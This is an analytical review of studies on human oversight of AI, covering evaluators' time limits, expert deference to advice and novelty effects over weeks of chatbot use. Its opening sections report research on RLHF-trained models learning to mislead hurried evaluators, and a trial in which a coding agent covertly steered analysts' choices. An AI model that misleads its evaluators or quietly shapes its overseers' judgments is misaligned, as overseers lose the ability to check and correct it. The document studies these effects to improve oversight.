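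The researchers also used a modest sample of wrong answers, choosing about 100 questions in each setup that the model got wrong both before and after training. The claim that RLHF causes this rests on just three trained models, regardless of how many people judged them.

Bowkis and colleagues expect the same effect in AI-written research, where training on human approval would leave the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. But in December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs had made Wen and colleagues' RLHF training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. They corrected the problems in one experiment and found no evidence for the original claim, though they accept that their own evidence isn't comprehensive.

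Their post includes a response from Wen and colleagues, whose original paper reports that models rewarded directly for correct answers became more accurate and misled people far less. This result suggests that the training software worked when the reward was right, but it doesn't show that the reward based on human feedback was realistic.

The criticism is more about what caused the misleading answers than how people reacted to them. The evaluators accepted more of the wrong answers from the trained models, whatever made those answers persuasive. If Chandna and colleagues are right, the study still shows that hurried evaluators can miss such a change, but it gives little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces it.

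### What a time limit does

Researchers may limit evaluators' time so that capable people can stand in for less capable ones, as in the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, or to imitate ordinary working conditions. Wen and colleagues point out that much feedback on chatbots comes from untrained, anonymous users who may spend about a minute on it. They also justify their own three-minute limit by citing earlier studies, including the two-turn debate experiment by Parrish and colleagues, in which judges had five minutes.

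The evaluators had three minutes, which at normal reading speed is enough for about a tenth to a fifth of a QuALITY passage. Even before RLHF, they were right only 57% to 59% of the time, when guessing would score 50%. They used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF. Wen and colleagues take this as evidence that people tried equally hard, but it also means that anyone who wanted to check further could not.

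A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose an evaluator has time to find the decisive passage for a share $s$ of wrong answers and always rejects those. The evaluator accepts a share $a$ of the others because the argument sounds right. Then

$$\text{share of wrong answers accepted} = (1-s)\,a$$

If $s$ is 0.15, the first row of the table implies that $a$ rose from 0.48 to 0.77, which raised acceptance from 41% to 65%. If people had enough time to raise $s$ to 0.9, the same increase in persuasiveness would raise acceptance only from about 5% to 8%. They would be just as easy to persuade, but acceptance would stay low because they would seldom have to rely on the argument.

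More time might help less with programming. The trained model's faulty programs often passed the students' own tests, so another ten minutes of similar tests might only have made the students more confident in those programs. They spent an average of 9 minutes on each program from the model before RLHF and 9.3 minutes on each program from the model after it, close to the time limit in both cases.

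McAleese and colleagues' study gives reason to doubt that more time alone would be enough. Their contractors took about 50 minutes and still caught fewer planted bugs than the models did. The researchers blame short reviews most, then gaps in knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with a particular Python library, and then the difficulty of the bugs. A critic can help with all three, but extra time won't help reviewers learn a library they don't know exists.

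Pay could also affect the results. Saunders and colleagues paid their contractors by the hour, so the contractors lost no money by checking carefully. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a right verdict on the reading task and $1.50 otherwise. On the programming task, students who said they were certain earned $9 if they were right and $1 if they were wrong. Those who expressed some doubt earned $4 if right and $2 if wrong, and those who chose "unsure" earned $2. A student with an even chance of being right would therefore make $5 on average by claiming certainty and $3 by expressing some doubt.

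This payment scheme discouraged people from admitting uncertainty, as Wen and colleagues intended, and they warn against reading the confidence ratings as probabilities. They counted "unsure" as a rejection, so the payments may have led students to accept more wrong programs. But the payments were the same before and after RLHF, so they can't easily explain the increase. Higher stakes might not have helped much, since a bonus made no detectable difference in the first study by Recchia and colleagues.

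### Crossing skill with time

Wen and colleagues note that they did not vary their evaluators' ability. A study that varied both ability and time could separate these two explanations for why evaluators accept more wrong programs after RLHF. Novice and expert programmers would have either 10 or 50 minutes for each program, and everyone would judge programs from before and after RLHF. The study would compare the increase in wrong programs accepted across the groups.

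| What happens to the increase | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| It disappears for everyone with 50 minutes | People lacked time |
| It disappears for experts at either time limit | People lacked knowledge |
| It disappears only for experts with 50 minutes | Checking takes both |
| It remains in all four groups | The errors escape ordinary checking |

If the increase remained in all four groups, developers would have the most reason to invest in critics, since neither more time nor better evaluators would solve the problem. Giving half of each group a critic in the same study would show whether critics undo the increase. Neither OpenAI study could test this, because neither compared a model's answers before and after RLHF.

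Such a study would need far more than ten programmers. Wen and colleagues' p-value implies that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 20 points. With that much variation, the study would need about 15 people in each of the four groups, or 60 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that extra time removes a 14-point increase for everyone. Detecting that extra time removes the increase only for experts would take about 60 people in each group, or 240 in all, because the study must compare one difference with another.

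A study of 240 people would take up to 6,000 hours if each person judged 50 programs, which is roughly what each student would have judged if they had split the work equally. Wen and colleagues' whole study took 150 hours. A smaller first study could give the same programmers both time limits, on different programs. It would need only about 30 people but would leave the question of skill for later.

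### What the wider research on people and AI adds

Recchia and colleagues cite a review that shows the same tension outside alignment research. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (interval 0.07 to 0.39). A study can therefore correctly report that AI helped people even when the AI alone would have done better.

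The OpenAI studies mostly measured improvement over people alone. When McAleese and colleagues also compared people using CriticGPT with CriticGPT alone, the person's contribution was to remove false alarms. That is valuable for oversight, where it may be unsafe to leave the decision to the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise consider improvement over people alone a useful measure when law, ethics or safety rules out full automation.

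Their results depended strongly on who was better at the task.

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| Person stronger than AI | +0.46 |
| AI stronger than person | −0.54 |
| Choosing between given options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 (not significant) |

One team's experiments illustrate the first two rows. People scored 81% at classifying birds and the AI scored 73%, and together they reached 90%. People scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews and the AI scored 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. If so, oversight will become harder as models improve, because people will be worse at recognizing when to overrule them.

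Saunders and colleagues' results fit well with the difference between choosing and creating. Their model's critiques clearly helped people write criticisms, which is open-ended work, but made little difference when people chose between two answers. Wen and colleagues' evaluators also had to choose. The pattern is suggestive at most, because only 34 of the 370 results came from creative tasks and the experiments differed in many other ways.

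Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of participant type or of whether the AI explained its suggestions, and they did not report time limits as a factor. Their method gives more weight to experiments with more participants but does not account for the number of test items. One experiment estimated accuracy from as few as 15 images, so its result could depend heavily on which images the researchers picked.

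Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract the numbers. By October 2026 the new analysis covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. This time crowdworkers benefited less than other participants, and people gained more when the AI gave an explanation. The researchers treat these patterns as ideas for future experiments because they didn't assign the conditions themselves.

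They also found signs that smaller studies report larger benefits over people alone, which may reflect selective publication. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI working alone, so for more than 90% of them it is impossible to tell whether the AI would have done better without the person.

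## Professionals as participants

Most of the people who accepted a model's mistakes in earlier experiments were hired non-experts or students. Freelancers grew more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them, and student programmers approved more faulty code from a model after it was trained with RLHF. Experiments published in 2026 gave analysts, physicians and teachers AI advice on tasks close to their own work, and the advice swayed all three groups. People often attribute the earlier results to the choice of participants and argue that professionals would do better. How far the 2026 experiments answer that argument depends on what each group was expert in.

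### The parts of expertise

Someone who oversees an AI system can draw on knowledge of the subject, knowledge of the system, and skill at evaluation. A nurse who has used a diagnostic program for years may know less about hearts than a cardiologist but more about when the program fails. Evaluation is a separate skill that includes choosing what to check and recognizing when the evidence isn't good enough to decide.

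A job title is a poor guide to a person's expertise in a particular task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) therefore rates expertise by task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. The analysis covers about 400,000 sessions in which people directed Claude Code, a coding agent. Sessions by apparent novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or higher. Occupation mattered less, since in sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%.

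The sample is very large, but Claude rated both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user. A session that went well for other reasons could make its user look more expert, so part of the relationship between expertise and success may come from how Anthropic measured them.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

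*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reported a randomized trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistical work of estimating what effect something had. According to Anthropic's summary of the trial, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), the researchers wanted to test the common assumption that experts still make the important decisions when an agent writes the code and offers advice.

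Each analyst spent about an hour using Claude Code to study data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidized an advisory service that farms could choose to join, and its board had to decide whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. According to a Chinese press report, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), the board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%. The analysts had to estimate the gain and recommend what to do.

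Along the way they faced five decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists with the two options for each.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Adjust for differences in level between farms | Compare how much farms changed (difference-in-differences) |
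| Farms the result covers | All members | Enrolled farms |
| Weighting | By production | Every farm equally |
| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

A competent analyst could defend either option. For each person and each decision, a coin flip determined which one the agent would favor. For example, one analyst's agent might argue for yield per hectare, while another's might argue for yield per unit of cost. According to a German press report, KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to take the assigned side, but also to stay honest, leave the data alone and change its mind if the evidence clearly pointed the other way.

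The coin flips let the researchers measure the agent's influence without knowing the right answer. If the agent had no influence, analysts would end up on its side half the time by chance. On the first four decisions, they ended up on its side 86% of the time.

That doesn't mean the agent changed 86% of the decisions, because some analysts would have chosen the same option anyway. If $E$ is the difference that the coin flip made to the chance of choosing an option, then

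$$\text{share agreeing with the agent} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{E}{2}$$

A share of 86% gives an effect of 72 percentage points, the figure Herdagdelen and colleagues report. Roughly speaking, the coin determined 72 of every 100 decisions, and in half of the other 28 the analyst happened to agree with the agent.

### How the analysts explained their choices

When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. Just over half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. These percentages fit 37, 7 and 25 people out of 48, so two people may not have answered. With a sample of that size, the share of similar analysts who would mention the agent could be from about 7% to 27%.

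People who find an argument convincing usually give the argument as their reason and leave out where it came from, just as few analysts would name the textbook that taught them a method. The 15% is therefore not a sign of concealment or self-deception. Most participants also remembered their decisions accurately. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether people were persuaded or just went along.

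The 77% also needs a comparison, because there are a limited number of good reasons to measure yield per hectare, and an analyst working alone might give the same ones. Some of the repetition was nearly word for word, which is better evidence of borrowing.

The agent often had no opposing view to overcome. KIberblick reports that on 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one. On 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When analysts had taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. That estimate is based on far fewer decisions than the main result, probably no more than about 46 of the 200.

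Accepting the agent's advice may also have been sensible. 凤凰网 reports serious flaws in 55% of analyses done without the agent and 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with the agent. An analyst who sees the agent get the code right has some reason to accept its advice on a question where either answer is acceptable. The trial therefore shows that experts let an agent choose between defensible options, but it provides no estimate of how often they would accept a wrong one.

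This kind of influence still matters for oversight, because a reviewer checking the finished analysis for mistakes would find nothing wrong with the choice.

### Why 50 people settle one effect and leave another open

The evidence for the 72-point effect is very strong. Fifty people made four decisions each, about 200 in total, though one person's decisions may resemble each other. In the worst case, where each person counts as a single observation, the 95% interval for the 86% figure runs from about 74% to 93%, far above the 50% expected by chance. An effect this large would usually be detected with only 20 people making one decision each.

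The result for the final recommendation is much less certain. Herdagdelen and colleagues publicly registered in advance the four effects they would test. When the agent favored one recommendation over the other, analysts were 17 points more likely to choose it, but the p-value of 0.069 misses the usual threshold for significance.

Each analyst made only one recommendation, so this test has a quarter of the data. The effect is also much smaller, and by the inverse-square rule, detecting 17 points takes about 18 times as many people as detecting 72. A simple comparison would need roughly 260 people for 80% power. With 50 people, it would detect a true effect of 17 points only about one time in four.

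The p-value of 0.069 is lower than a simple comparison would give. Two groups of 25 with a 17-point gap have a two-sided p-value of about 0.2, or a one-sided p-value of about 0.1. The registered analysis must have gained precision elsewhere, perhaps by adjusting for the other four coin flips. If 0.069 is two-sided, it implies an interval from about −1 to +35 points; if it is one-sided, the interval is about −5 to +40. In both cases, the agent's direct effect on the recommendation could be zero or twice the measured size.

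Another registered effect is equally uncertain. Analysts seemed 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate when the agent favored that policy (p = 0.110). If the effect is real, it would be the most worrying result in the trial, because it would mean experts were setting aside their own findings.

The analysts followed the agent less on the recommendation than on the earlier choices, and the gap between 72 and 17 points is too wide to be due to chance. But the earlier choices may have determined the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the first four coin flips predicted 82% of the recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common one would have been right 61% of the time. This could happen because a different measure or method can move the estimated gain above or below the board's threshold.

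The 82% also comes from about 50 people. Four coin flips have 16 possible combinations, so each combination had about three people. A rule that predicted the most common recommendation in each combination would be right about three quarters of the time for these same people, even if the flips had no effect. The 82% is therefore convincing only if the prediction rule was simpler or was tested on people whose data weren't used to create it.

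### Whose judgment the trial measured

KIberblick reports several of the trial's limitations from the paper. The agent was instructed to take a side, the trial used only one task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to the subject. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers also registered their plan after 17 people had already started. The late registration hardly matters for an effect of 72 points, but small changes in the planned test could change whether a result with a p-value of 0.069 counts as significant.

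The instruction to take a side may be fairly realistic, because the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs even without an assigned position. In the trial, coin flips spread the analysts across both options. But analysts who all used the same uninstructed agent would tend to make the same choices, and their agreement could look like independent confirmation.

According to 凤凰网, research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. They may still make a difference that the trial was too small to detect. With 16 less experienced analysts and 34 others, the trial could at best reliably detect a 15-point gap in how often the two groups sided with the agent, and the gap may have needed to be as large as 30 points.

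But inexperience can't explain the main result. Even if the 16 least experienced people sided with the agent on all 64 of their decisions, the other 34 people must have made the remaining 108 of the 172 decisions that went its way. That is 79% of their 136 decisions.

### Physicians with a failing aid

Herdagdelen and colleagues could not count mistakes because their questions had no right answers. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) used heart sound recordings with known answers. Forty-eight participants classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI system. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in testing, then lowered its accuracy from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten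 and zero on the last ten.

Participants' accuracy with the advice fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They weren't copying the system at the end, or they would have scored zero. Half the participants gave their own answer before seeing the advice, and the accuracy of those first answers didn't fall significantly, so tiredness is unlikely to have caused the decline. In the last three blocks, these unaided answers were more accurate than the aided ones.

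Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed. Participants' confidence in their own unaided answers dropped even though the answers were no worse, and it dropped sooner than their trust in the system did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people doubted themselves because they had heard the system was 96% accurate.

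Answering first did not protect people from bad advice, although the researchers had expected it to. In the last block, people who answered first scored 52% and people who saw the advice first scored 65%. The change in performance over the four blocks differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.037), but comparing the last block alone gives a p-value of about 0.09. The effect of answering first in that block could be anything from 27 points worse to 2 points better. These results don't establish that answering first does harm, but they make a sizable benefit unlikely under these conditions.

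A larger experiment found the benefit that Schlicker and colleagues were looking for. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, studied trainee teachers at one Chinese university, about 160 of whom judged classroom cases with AI advice that was misleading half the time. When the advice was misleading, people who recorded a judgment before seeing the advice had 1.9 times the odds of a correct answer, which would raise a score of 50% to about 66%. The order made no significant difference when the advice was good.

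The studies differ in so many ways that sample size alone is a poor explanation for the disagreement. Yan's participants had to give a reason as well as a choice, so after writing down why a pupil was struggling, they could compare that reason with the AI system's account. A participant who answers "abnormal" and then reads "normal" has only the two verdicts and a claim of 96% accuracy to go on.

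The abstract by Schlicker and colleagues refers to "48 physicians", but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and only 11 were experienced physicians. The researchers found no effect of experience on the results, but with 11 experienced physicians and 37 others, the study had 80% power only to detect a difference of about one standard deviation, or roughly 25 points in the last block. The experiment is better evidence about doctors early in their careers than about senior cardiologists.

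### The same grades with a different label

InternetUA's *Вчителі довіряють ШІ, навіть коли він помиляється* (2026) describes a study in *PNAS Nexus* of how people respond to advice they believe comes from an AI system, separate from the quality of the advice. Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos asked more than 1,300 Greek teachers to review unfairly low grades for pupils' work. Some teachers were told that an AI system had given the grades, and others that a fellow teacher had. They were less likely to correct the grades when they believed an AI system was responsible.

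Press accounts disagree about whether the AI label made teachers more or less likely to intervene. Parker (2026), in *Humans Monitoring AI*, reports that the experiment was preregistered and that the "equity gap" was 22% larger with the label, but describes teachers as more inclined to intervene against a harsh AI system. InternetUA's version is probably right, because it quotes Megalokonomou saying that teachers rely on AI results without properly questioning them and that errors go uncorrected. The larger gap would also fit this version if it measures the unfairness that remained after teachers made their corrections. Because the 22% is relative, calculating how many marks a pupil would lose requires the size of the original gap.

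The sample is large enough to detect a small effect, about 0.16 standard deviations with two equal groups. It also allows comparisons between kinds of teacher, for which 50 people would be far too few. Younger teachers, those with advanced degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge the AI system, so being confident with technology evidently doesn't mean knowing when a particular system fails.

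The three groups of professionals brought different kinds of expertise.

| | Subject | AI system | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 analysts | Knew the methods, new to farming | Unaware that it had an assigned position | Used to choosing methods |
| 48 physicians and students | From final-year students to senior doctors | Told that it was 96% accurate | Rated their own listening skill as average |
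| 1,300 teachers | Grading pupils' work | Told only that an AI system gave the grade | Grading is part of their job |

None of these experiments selected people for their knowledge of how the particular AI system fails, so professionals might still oversee a system well once they had learned its weaknesses. The physicians had some chance to learn, but they had only 40 recordings, and the researchers didn't tell them after each one whether the system had been right.

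A July 2026 experiment in *PLOS Digital Health* gave doctors evidence of a system's mistakes. DHInsights reports that they still tended to trust its classification of patients over results that contradicted it. However, the disease was fictitious, so the doctors couldn't use their medical knowledge to recognize that the classification was wrong. The experiment tested how well doctors learn from evidence and can't show what they would do with a disease they had treated for years.

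### Experts and novices on the same task

The best support for the view that experts do better comes from a study in *Nature Medicine* that gave the same dermatology tool to people with different levels of training. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the study had nearly 800 participants, from laypeople to primary care physicians. The tool explained its diagnoses in plain language. A persuasive explanation made laypeople more likely to trust the diagnosis, whether it was right or wrong. This effect weakened sharply with clinical training but didn't disappear.

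The heart-sound system gave a verdict without an explanation. Medical training may help most when there is an explanation to check, since a doctor can notice that the stated reasons don't fit the rash. If so, that would be encouraging for oversight methods such as debate and critique, which produce reasons. Nobody has yet tested this by giving the same doctors the same advice with and without reasons and comparing their performance with that of laypeople.

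Experience also helps more with some items than with others. *The coming era of a new auscultation system for analyzing respiratory sounds* collects results on how well medical staff recognize lung sounds through a stethoscope. In one comparison, hospital staff physicians identified 97% of crackles, residents 59% and intensive-care nurses 47%. The staff physicians identified 87% of wheezes, and the residents 80%. Researchers who tested only wheezes would conclude that seniority hardly matters, even though it makes a large difference for crackles.

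The same review reports agreement among physicians using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. With detailed categories, agreement ranged from 0.04 for low-pitched rattling sounds to 0.43 for high-pitched wheezes. When the researchers merged the categories, it rose to about 0.6. Sandwiching experiments need experts to check the final answers, and a single expert's judgment would be an unreliable standard for questions that require such detailed distinctions.

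Experts may also be worse than novices at seeing their own biases. The Transmitter recounts an experiment in which researchers showed real estate agents and students property listings with altered prices. The agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, yet the listed price influenced their valuations as much as the students'. Students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents mostly denied it and cited the neighborhood or the property's features. This resembles the analysts who gave the AI agent's arguments as their own reasons, though a farm analyst who repeats a good argument has at least given a real reason.

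The Transmitter also mentions a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer help. The six most skilled were worse at detecting difficult cancers with the help. Six people are very few, and if the researchers identified the best readers by their unaided scores, some of the six had scored well partly by luck. Their scores would probably have dropped on a second reading with or without the computer.

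### Why novices still belong in these studies

For some methods, novices are the right participants because they will be the users. Developers collect chatbot feedback from the general public, and Anthropic's coding sessions include many people who don't work in software. Testing a coding assistant with only professional programmers would leave out lawyers and accountants who now write programs with its help.

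The other argument for using novices comes from sandwiching, in which they stand in for people overseeing systems beyond anyone's expertise. Experts could fill that role only if the model were also stronger.

But ordinary novices may also be inexperienced at weighing evidence, so a better stand-in might be someone skilled at evaluation but new to the subject. The 50 analysts came close, since they had professional training in method but no background in farming. Their deference is therefore more relevant to advanced oversight than their unfamiliarity with farms might suggest. However, they were doing an analysis with the agent, and nobody had asked them to oversee it.

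Researchers can also recruit enough novices to isolate a cause. *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers chose difficult questions on which the AI advice was wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. Access to the advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers. People with access were right about a third as often as those without it, yet nearly twice as confident. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for mistakes helped, but people still declined much less often than they did without AI.

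Since all the advice was wrong, these numbers don't show whether AI access helps or harms people overall. They do show that advice changes people's willingness to decline to answer a question. Researchers could now test that single effect on a small group of professionals.

### What scarce experts do to a sample

The difference in sample size determines which effects each study can find. The table assumes two equal groups and 80% power.

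| Participants | Number | Smallest detectable difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians and students, heart sounds | 48 | 0.8 |
| Physicians, diagnostic cases | 72 | 0.7 |
| Trainee teachers with AI advice | 160 | 0.4 |
| Greek teachers | 1,300 | 0.16 |

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested prompts meant to stop doctors from accepting a language model's output uncritically. In the trial, 72 physicians each evaluated six cases. Such nudges usually have modest effects, which a trial of this size could easily miss.

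Because professionals are scarce, researchers may recruit through personal contacts, besides including students in a sample of physicians. Schlicker and colleagues used posters, direct approaches and snowball sampling, in which participants bring in people they know. Participants who trained together may share habits, so their answers may be correlated. If 48 doctors came in groups of eight and the correlation within a group were 0.1, the design effect would be 1.7 and the effective sample size about 28.

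A small random sample gives slightly more precise estimates when the whole profession is tiny. If only 200 people in the world can do a job, a random sample of 50 includes a quarter of them, and the margin of error is about 13% narrower than the usual formula gives. This gain applies only to claims about those 200 people as they are now.

Herdagdelen and colleagues' design gets more data from each expert by randomizing every decision separately. Fifty people supplied about 200 randomized comparisons on the main question, without extra recruiting. The same approach would suit the physicians, whose AI system could be right or wrong in random order within each session. It can't help with a final recommendation, which each person makes only once. To study that, researchers would have to recruit about 210 more analysts or give the same 50 several different projects.

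A cheaper plan is to estimate small effects with laypeople and use experts only to check for large differences. Suppose a large study finds that laypeople accept 60% of a system's wrong answers. Thirty experts judging one wrong answer each would be enough to reliably distinguish that rate from an expert rate of 35% or lower, but not from one of 50%.

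## Novelty, practice and fatigue over weeks of use

The analysts who let an AI agent choose their methods had worked with it for about an hour. Many other participants in these studies, including professionals, also judged a system on the day they first used it. Someone whose job is to review AI output would use the same system for months. Over that time, the system stops feeling new, the reviewer gains skill and gets tired, and their idea of a good answer may shift.

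### Four curves that start in the same hour

Novelty, practice and fatigue would each affect a person's results differently over several weeks. As novelty fades, ratings that started high drop quickly and then level off. With practice, accuracy climbs steeply and then flattens. Fatigue lowers performance during each session, and rest restores it, though boredom may lower the starting point from week to week. Drifting standards have no typical pattern. A labeler may grow stricter or more lenient, slowly or all at once, and nobody will notice unless the labeler sees the same answer again.

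A one-hour study records only the early effects of novelty, practice and fatigue, which can cancel out. Participants in the ten-person sandwiching experiment barely improved between the first and second halves, which could mean that they learned nothing or that they learned and tired at about the same rate. Repeated use can also have opposing effects on one person. In *Participant Perceptions of a Robotic Coach Conducting Positive Psychology Exercises* (2022), one participant felt better prepared in later sessions but reflected less, because the robot had become predictable.

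Two methods can swap places as a result. Suppose reviewers rate two tools for checking AI answers on a 100-point scale. Tool A writes a lively summary of possible problems, and its rating falls from 80 to 62 as the summaries become familiar. Tool B is a plain search panel that takes practice, and its rating rises from 62 to 74. If both ratings settle at the same pace, then after $t$ further sessions

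$$\text{rating} = \text{final} + (\text{first} - \text{final})\,e^{-t/6}$$

Tool A leads by 18 points in the first session and by 1 point in the sixth, but trails by 11 in the twentieth, at the end of the fourth week. A one-hour study would therefore favor Tool A, even though people prefer the other tool a month later. Recruiting 2,000 people instead of 200 for that study would only make the researchers more confident in Tool A.

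Some robots move in ways meant to influence people's choices. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) reports that existing methods work for a handful of interactions and then fail. They assume that people will always respond to the same movement in the same way, but people learn to ignore or avoid it.

### What robots in homes have shown

Robotics researchers tracked people's reactions over months well before chatbots became common. De Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk (2016), in *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes*, placed 70 robots with users for up to six months and collected data at six points. Users' evaluations fell at first and rose again later. The researchers attribute the rise to the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like something more as it grows familiar. If they had stopped at the low point, they would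 have concluded that people tire of home robots.

A late rise in ratings can also come from dropout. If 30 owners rate a robot at 80 and 40 rate it at 50, the average is 63. If half of the owners who gave it 50 then leave the study, the average rises to 68 even though no one has changed their rating.

Some robots show no early drop in ratings. In *Creating a Robot Coach for Mindfulness and Wellbeing* (2020), participants took repeated mindfulness sessions with either a human coach or a robot that the coach controlled remotely. General impressions of both stayed level, and ratings of the robot's movement and conversation went up. The human coach is a useful comparison because a change that appeared with both coaches would probably come from the exercises.

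Matheus, Ramnauth and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term interactions with social robots*, reviewed 120 long-term studies published between 2003 and 2023. They define long-term as more than three sessions across three consecutive days. *An extended framework for characterizing social robots* (2019) instead reserves the term for use that continues after the novelty effect has faded. A study could easily meet the first definition but not the second, so the 120 studies may not all show what people think of a robot once it is familiar. *Technology Acceptance in Socially Assistive Robots*, a review of how researchers measure people's acceptance of such robots, found that the studies it covered did not account for how long people had been in contact with a robot.

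Novelty effects can also return when a system changes. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time* (2026) reports that earlier work on several technologies found these effects strongest just after a system was introduced or modified. If an AI product changes every few weeks, they may never fully fade.

Long studies have their own measurement problem, since people stop noticing what they do every day. *Robots in the Wild* gave robot vacuum cleaners to 30 households and made 149 home visits over six months, about five per household. The study had to develop ways of asking about routines that owners no longer noticed.

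### A month with a chatbot

The best evidence on novelty in ratings of AI comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They enrolled 2,028 British adults to talk with a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking. At one extreme it joked, expressed feelings and tried to build a bond, and at the other it was formal and distant. Each participant used one version throughout and rated it after every conversation. Of those enrolled, 1,820 finished, and the dropout rate did not differ between versions.

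In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking (warm) models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the lead was 4 points. Ratings had fallen by about 0.17 points per session for the warm models and risen by 0.19 for the cold ones. At that pace the lead would disappear in the seventh week, but it could equally have leveled off at 3 points. Ratings of helpfulness barely differed between warm and cold models, and the difference stayed stable over the month. Novelty therefore seems to have affected how much people enjoyed the models more than how useful they found them.

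A one-session study would have picked the right winner here but made its lead nearly three times too large. For another comparison in the same trial, it would have picked the wrong winner. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics. Personal conversations began 2.6 points more engaging, but this advantage shrank by 0.22 points per session. At that rate, political conversations would have drawn level around the thirteenth session and been about 1.6 points ahead by the twentieth. Personal conversations would still have had an average advantage of 0.5 points over the month, close to the reported 0.55. The final gap is small, and the paper doesn't test it separately, but it is a measured case of the swap in the example above.

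Each week, participants felt sadder that their conversations were over, especially with the warm models, even though they also felt less understood. Much of that increase came in the final week, so it may partly be a reaction to losing access. The warm models did not measurably improve emotional health compared with the cold ones. The 95% interval for that difference extends only 0.05 standard deviations either side of zero, so this null result is far more informative than those from the small studies described earlier.

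A trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI recruited a similar number of people but is harder to interpret. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 2,539 participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They divided participants among nine combinations of text or voice and type of conversation. Only 981 people (39%) completed the study.

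Average use stayed at about 5.3 minutes a day for all four weeks, but this is weak evidence against a novelty effect because the researchers had asked for five minutes. They also excluded anyone who missed the task three days in a row or averaged fewer than ten messages per session, which would remove the people who had lost interest. These exclusions came after random assignment, so if one version bored more people than another, the remaining groups may no longer be comparable.

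Participants' loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the month. Fang and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot, and they acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But participants chose how much to use it beyond the minimum, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused the differences. The baseline for dependence was also a survey at the end of the first week, so the analysis can't detect any dependence that developed in the first few days.

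In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness (p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after participants had gone back to using AI (p = 0.02). Most participants used AI mainly for work, and some said they had asked other people for help during the break. Participants were already used to the chatbot, so any novelty effect would have come from going without it. The lasting difference makes it less likely that novelty alone explains the benefit.

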